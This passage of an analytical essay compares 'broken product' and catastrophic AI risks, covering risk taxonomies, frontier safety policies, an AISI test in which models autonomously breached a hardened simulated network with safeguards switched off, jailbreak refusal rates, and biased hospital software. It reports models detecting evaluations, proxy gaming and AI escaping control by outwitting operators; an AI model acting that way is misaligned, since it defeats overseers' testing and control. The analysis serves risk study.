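Luck may also partly explain the record. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its crew had no radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, which would have been enough on any other Soviet submarine in the area. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. A launch would have been close to a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense, because the officers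 would have caused a disaster without knowing a crucial fact.

Speed and scale make the comparison even weaker. Arkhipov had time to argue, but an automated system may act thousands of times before anyone looks. Michigan's agency let MIDAS impose fines with no human check. Every copy of a model can also share the same flaw, whereas different people tend to make different errors. An input that turns up once in a million uses will occur about ten times a day in a system with ten million daily uses. Shah and colleagues themselves warn that supervision gets harder "at machine scale and speed", though they mean systems more capable than their supervisors.

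Scale also helps with repairs, because developers can correct every copy at once. A staged release should expose a shared flaw while few people depend on the system. These remedies work if somebody notices the early errors and can stop the release. They are least convincing in the military settings that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, where rivals may feel forced to automate and an accident could escalate before anyone can step in. Setting mistakes aside makes sense as a way to divide up research, since mistakes need different methods. As an estimate of how likely a severe AI mistake is, it relies heavily on a comparison with human errors, which are slower and more varied.

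### Loss of control as a malfunction

AI safety researchers differ on how to separate broken systems from dangerous ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio chaired and over 100 experts helped prepare, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, directly after a section on reliability.

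| Kind of harm | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Grey and Segerie | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person sets out to do harm | Malicious use | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| People lose control of an AI system | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Misalignment | Malfunctions |
| An error or accident that nobody intended | Organizational risks | Mistakes | An amplifier of other risks | Malfunctions |
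| Harm with no single culprit | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |

A critic could fairly take this as support for treating an uncontrollable AI as a defective product, since it fails to stay under its makers' control as they wanted. But "malfunction" in this sense doesn't distinguish systems by skill, so one that escapes control by outwitting its operators would share a heading with one that invents a legal citation. The report also covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so a crude fraud detector like MIDAS falls outside its scope.

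### Capability thresholds

AI companies link capability to danger in their safety policies. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues described it in 2025, staff test whether a model has the abilities that a severe attack would require. If it lacks them, staff can argue that it needs no special safeguards. Otherwise, the company strengthens its protection against theft and restricts what users can get from the model.

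Anthropic's first policy went further, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It matched levels of capability with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if it was well short of the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with outside review. It puts its notes on the safety levels in an appendix, which suggests that passing a threshold is less closely tied to a fixed response. Capability can still trigger a duty, such as the report on sabotage risk that Anthropic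 has promised for every frontier model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's thresholds for hacking ability include "High" and, above it, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

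These policies depend on tests that can find a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become harder because models now more often detect that they are being tested, so a developer could miss what they can do. Tests can also be inconclusive. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. And a threshold for dangerous skill doesn't protect people from systems that lack skill, such as MIDAS, which would have passed every one of these checks.

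### The hardest simulated network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a test that bears on OpenAI's rating. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

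GPT-5.6 Sol's lack of skill would have protected a company with a network like this one, but that protection ended with the next generation of models. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both newer models are Critical.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The network was also small, with none of the cloud services that most organisations use. Part of OpenAI's definition is whether the models could do the same to many real critical systems, and a simulation can't settle that.

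AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test doesn't show how large the pool of attackers that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would be. It does suggest that someone with an unrestricted copy would need little skill to attack a similar network, so the risk depends heavily on who can get one. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, although OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. The attackers the NCSC described in November often used cheap open models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring them.

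## How the safety camp answers the claim about broken systems, and what the evidence shows

A critic of AI products can accept that capable models make good hackers and still say that faulty products have harmed more people so far. Safety researchers give four answers. First, many "broken" products succeeded at the wrong goal. Second, malfunctions become rarer as systems improve, while other dangers grow. Third, the most common harm now won't necessarily be the worst one later. Fourth, both concerns have the same causes and remedies, so nobody has to choose between them.

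### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the product's inputs, its scores, the target it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

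The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

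The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race, and it did so about equally accurately for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Even a perfect forecast of cost would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

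To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
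| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three models, the one trained on the hospital's own costs was the best at finding expensive patients, and it selected the fewest Black patients. A model trained to predict illness instead nearly doubled their share. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. The new target cut the measured bias by 84% with the same kind of data and training process.

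Hendrycks and colleagues call this case proxy gaming, while Raji and colleagues list it among products that don't work. Both descriptions fit, because the software found expensive patients when its buyers wanted to find sick ones. But anyone who takes "doesn't work" to mean "predicts badly" would ask for a more accurate model of cost, which would not have helped. An audit could miss the problem in the same way. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products, including this one, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. Raji and colleagues favour testing whether a product does what its vendor claims. That test would have caught the fault, because the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

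The software predicted the convenient stand-in for illness that its makers had picked. It didn't look for a loophole, so "gaming" is a strong word for what happened. There is also a limit to how much harm better forecasting could do here, because a forecast can't be better than perfect. Hendrycks and colleagues' larger claim, that more intelligent systems will be better at gaming their goals, applies to systems that choose actions. An AI agent told to reduce a hospital's costs might discourage sick patients from seeking care, and a more capable agent might find more ways to do it. So the case is good evidence that capability doesn't fix a bad target, but not that the harm grows with capability.

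Wrong goals don't explain every failure either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool made by the medical software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Finding sepsis was the right goal, but the tool was bad at it. Raji and colleagues didn't sort their cases by whether the goal was wrong or the system was bad at reaching it, so their sample can't show which problem is more common.

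### Fewer errors, but not none

Google DeepMind's researchers expect mistakes to become rarer as AI becomes more capable. Driverless cars are some of the best evidence that a system can become safer than the people it replaces. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) notes that people resist driverless cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

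Driverless cars have still driven into construction areas and got in the way of emergency vehicles, and Waymo has recalled its software more than once. A fleet can have a low average crash rate and behave badly in rare situations, because those situations add little to the average. Police can deal with a human driver who ignores a road closure, but a fault in software shared by a whole fleet may affect every car.

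A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total. If a system's error rate falls by 80% but its use grows fivefold, it makes as many errors as before. Waymo's rides mostly replace trips that a person would have driven, so total crashes should fall. But a chatbot that answers legal questions people would never have taken to a lawyer creates new opportunities for error.

General-purpose models show a similar gap between average and consistent performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt at all four variants.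 Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built each group from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. But it also shows that weaker models often can't reliably solve problems that are within their ability, which single-try scores don't show. Twelve representative models could solve nearly every group at least once, but the share they solved consistently ranged from 19% to 92%.

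Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 97% of the time, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the job. It would finish a 20-step job 54% of the time and a 50-step job 22% of the time. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because real agents can often notice and correct their errors, and Kelly and colleagues tested only single questions. But they help explain how a model can impress people in a short demonstration and still disappoint them on longer work.

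A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the other half of this reply, that different dangers grow as errors shrink. One generation of OpenAI models never broke into the institute's simulated network, and the next broke in every time. The two trends don't always go together, however. Waymo's cars became safer than human drivers without being able to hack networks or design viruses. If specialised systems can become reliable this way, society could prevent many malfunctions without building the general abilities that safety researchers fear.

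Records of AI incidents are a poor way to find out whether misuse is overtaking malfunction. Anyone comparing Waymo with human drivers can divide injuries by miles, but collections of press reports have no equivalent record of total use. A rise in reported failures could therefore mean more failures, more users or more interest from journalists. These collections undercount misuse, and they also miss malfunctions. The patients whom the hospital software passed over had no obvious way to find out, and only researchers with unusual access found the bias.

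### How bad it could get

Bengio writes that people have asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks because the subject distracts from the harm AI already does to human rights. He replies that people don't usually ask campaigners to stop talking about climate change because it might distract from child labour. He adds that people don't treat the need to adapt to current warming as a reason to ignore its long-term effects.

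He argues that a harm's importance depends on its size as well as its probability. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. He considers this far too high to support the objection that such worries resemble Pascal's wager, in which an infinite possible loss outweighs any doubt about whether it will happen.

The climate analogy works better as an argument about priorities than as one about evidence. Climate scientists have quantitative models whose predictions they can check against measurements. Bengio concedes that nobody has an equivalent for AI, and that the only numbers are people's subjective probabilities. He thinks these are worth taking seriously but not enough to drive policy by themselves.

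Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

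If Kapoor and colleagues are right, great capability need not lead quickly to great harm, and institutions would have some time to adapt. This is more reassuring about accidents in regulated industries than about misuse, because a hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before it changes how it works, while a criminal needs nobody's approval. Besides this delay, they want many kinds of defence, with alignment as only one of them, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these defences.

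A survey of specialists gives some support to both the safety researchers and their critics. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. These five risks had the highest expected severity:

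| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The list mostly supports the safety camp, since the risks from dangerous capabilities and weapons grow as AI improves. But "false information" means AI that spreads falsehoods inadvertently, which is a failure to do its job, and the experts' definition of competitive dynamics included companies rushing out "unsafe and error-prone systems". So even among the most severe risks, some of the expected harm comes from AI that works badly. The risk closest to everyday misplaced trust, "overreliance & unsafe use", ranked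 twentieth for severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

The percentages call for more caution than the general ranking because they average personal beliefs, and a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a purely financial loss of $100 billion. The experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that reading because the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked about the combined chance. The order within the top five also means little, since the mean scores differ by only 0.05.

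### Shared remedies and limited money

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that current harms can't be cleanly separated from future catastrophes. A company racing its rivals might spend less on information security, which could let thieves steal one of its models and criminals use it. Disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated power already do harm, and AI could make each much worse. They also warn that ignoring ongoing harms makes them seem normal, which could lead society to "drift into danger".

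Many of the safety researchers' remedies would suit a fraud detector as well as a frontier model. They want developers to show that a system is safe before going ahead, release it in stages, accept outside testing and face legal liability for damage. Raji and colleagues also want independent checks and effective legal remedies. Bengio thinks the two camps' concerns also share a cause, which is that companies profit from risks while others suffer the harm. One of his examples is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. It is much closer to the critics' faulty products than to a rogue AI. He regrets the infighting and thinks that, since both camps want public oversight, they should unite against companies that resist it.

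The critics reply that attention and money are limited. Bengio's comparison with climate change addresses the concern about attention better than the one about money. A democracy can discuss several problems at once, but a regulator has a limited budget, and an inspector it pays to test a new model for hacking ability can't check a state's unemployment software at the same time.

How much the two kinds of work overlap depends on whether the faulty product was built on a general-purpose model. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave the main responsibility for most risks to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that a safeguard built into a general-purpose model can reduce several risks. Better training, for example, might make a chatbot less likely to invent citations or help a hacker. But it would not help people misjudged by MIDAS or the hospital software,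 because neither was built on such a model. A law written only for frontier developers would not cover either product.

Research funding is harder for the two camps to share. If more capable systems make fewer mistakes, someone worried about broken products might welcome faster progress. Hendrycks and colleagues instead warn against "safetywashing", which includes presenting gains in general ability, such as better reasoning, as gains in safety. They want at least 30% of an AI company's research scientists to work on safety, and they favour work that improves safety more than general ability. Much of the research that would make chatbots more dependable could fail that test, even though it would help the people chatbots now mislead.
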